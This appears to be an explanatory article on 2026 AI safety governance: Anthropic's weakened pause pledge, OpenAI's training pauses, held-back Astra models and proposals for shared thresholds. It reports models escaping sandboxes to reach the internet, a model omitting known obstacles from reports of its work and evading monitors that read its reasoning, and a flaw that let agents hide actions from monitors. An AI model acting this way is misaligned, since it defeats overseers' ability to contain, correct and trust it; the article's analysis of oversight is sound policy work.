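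A test result led to the restrictions on Astra, and OpenAI says the model played no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's worst case was severe damage from cyberattacks, a much smaller harm than extinction. That probably made the decision easier, because the threshold described specific capabilities that testers could check for in Astra. The weakness is that OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough. It judged that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but did not say how much risk remained.

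### Anthropic's changed pledge

In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic also committed in advance that if a model needed safeguards the company could not yet provide, it would pause development until it could. Collman and colleagues noticed that an earlier version had also promised to manage the company's plans and finances so that it could support a pause, a promise Anthropic had since removed. The pledge was therefore already weaker than it looked, because a company that has not prepared for a pause will find it much harder to carry one out.

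In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Competition prompted the change, not a new worst case or an incident. The change has a serious argument behind it, since a pause may let a careless rival take the lead and leave the careful developer with less influence over what happens next.

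The new condition, that a company pauses only if it has a significant lead, makes the pledge weakest in a close race, when companies have the least time for safety work. Suppose two developers are level and both follow this rule. Neither has a lead, so neither pauses, even if each would be willing to stop alongside the other. Each company also judges for itself whether its lead is significant.

The change did Anthropic no direct harm and spared it an expensive obligation. The public lost a rule it could use to judge the company. That rule's value is hard to know, because nobody can say whether Anthropic would have obeyed it under pressure. Anthropic certainly still slows down. The Greek technology site InfoCom reported on 1 December, citing TechCrunch, that Anthropic had decided to delay the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. The company said the decision was unrelated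 to any safety incident. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), Anthropic told Axios that the purpose was to strengthen safety.

A company can therefore act cautiously without a pledge, and might do so more sensibly than if it were following a rule written years earlier. But a regulator can't base its plans on caution that the company may abandon when a rival catches up.

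### The pauses of summer and autumn

Most of the pauses in 2026 were at OpenAI. Several affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for achieving particular results.

| When | What stopped | What prompted it | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | The Hugging Face incident | Staff had to clear each kind of work separately before it resumed |
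| August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The incident, with test evidence about Astra | Two weeks of training, and longer for the largest run, which restarted on 28 August |
| 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days, a great deal of computing power for security tests, and no live internet in training since |
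| 28 September to 17 November | The next release of Astra | Doubts about how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved | Nearly two months without an improved version |

OpenAI's explanations of the August pause differ slightly. Its chief scientist and other staff told Axios that the new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) presented the pause as following from that breach, in which the models had also entered four other services. In September, OpenAI wrote that it had paused certain training for two weeks after the incident to strengthen its systems. The incident therefore seems to have led to the general pause, and the test result to the extra restrictions on Astra.

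Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored internal use of its models and the largest training runs, which it thought most dangerous. It did not monitor every training or test run in which a model could use tools. The Hugging Face incident began in a test, so the company had guarded against one plausible danger but missed another. It then required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff were expected to pause the work if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false.

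This was still not enough, because about three weeks after the largest run restarted, a research model exploited a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had reduced its models' possible internet connections after July but had kept some for purposes such as record-keeping and identity checks.

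During the September pause, OpenAI instead assumed that its models would try to escape by any route, and it had teams of AI agents search for those routes. The agents found flaws in almost all of the remaining services. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that, according to OpenAI, some of these flaws let agents leave their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the internet, but OpenAI found no route that an agent could trivially exploit while hiding from the monitors.

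The two responses suggest that worst-case reasoning can expose weaknesses that a review of past failures misses. After July, OpenAI fixed much of what had gone wrong and looked for similar problems. An exercise based on a determined escape attempt exposed many more weaknesses before a model used them. It took a lot of computing power but only 11 days, a small burden compared with the harm a more capable model might have done through the same weaknesses.

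Outsiders have checked only part of this work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had themselves found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its released products, but they had not verified the fixes.

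The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, or about 7% of a year, and some smaller projects continued in August. The pauses did not stop OpenAI from releasing models or seeking investment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. This is some evidence that a short pause need not seriously harm a developer, though a six-month pause might be very different.

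### A model that missed the bar

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour, and no incident involving that model prompted the decision. The company confirmed on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Bloomberg reports that it fell short because it was not good enough at staying within the limits users had set or at telling them what work it had done.

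OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Mowshowitz quotes its system card, in which OpenAI reports its safety tests. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it kept to its instructions and limits. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. It also showed more signs of recognising tests. It met the Critical level for hacking and was the first model OpenAI had released at the High level for AI self-improvement.

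OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported on its work, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, still had a problem of that kind. GPT-6.2 Astra may well be better than GPT-6.1 Astra, since the system card compares it with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also says it applied its strongest safeguards yet. But an advance commitment needs a standard that someone else can apply, and OpenAI has not published the bar in enough detail for an outsider to check whether GPT-6.2 Astra cleared it or the company lowered it.

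OpenAI has begun to replace some of these decisions with a regular procedure. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company confirmed it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, like those for aircraft and nuclear power stations, as an aspiration. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI admitted that these requirements slow its releases.

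Under this procedure, the developer must produce evidence before the work continues, which is better than waiting for an incident. It is unknown whether the procedure would stop an important model. On 24 November, Exame summarised Axios interviews with more than two dozen people and reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies or to stop training more advanced ones. Neither company had announced a general halt.

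### Commitments that cover rivals too

Competition weakened Anthropic's pledge, and OpenAI complains that its own pause put it at a disadvantage without any assurance that other laboratories had comparable standards. On 1 December InfoCom described a proposal from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, to address this. Companies would agree common standards and would have to show adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set level of ability. A developer that stopped would lose much less if every serious competitor had to stop at the same point.

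OpenAI would base the levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. The advantage of perplexity is that it measures a model's general progress, while a test for a particular danger can miss dangers that nobody thought of. But it doesn't show what the model could do or how much damage would follow.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and that it misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The values OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A developer close to a limit would have an incentive to choose a favourable way of measuring. The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have.

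Outside evaluators could supply some of the missing checks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to its internal systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will examine whether existing safeguards would detect a model that secretly worked against its developers. The evaluators could confirm that a model had crossed a threshold, but couldn't make OpenAI stop.

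A court might have more power. California has sued OpenAI, and its attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The state still has to prove these claims. A lawsuit can make carelessness expensive, but it usually follows harm, so it is a poor way to deal with a catastrophe that could happen only once.

HSE's rule about good practice could let a regulator act sooner. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, a measure it adopted in response to an incident. If the measure proves workable, a regulator with the necessary powers could require it of every developer without first settling how likely a catastrophe is. Inspectors could check it more easily than they could check whether a model's risk is "sufficiently" low. Developers would still need to make an advance commitment, because good practice is based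 on what companies have already tried, and the next model may need a safeguard that none of them has built.
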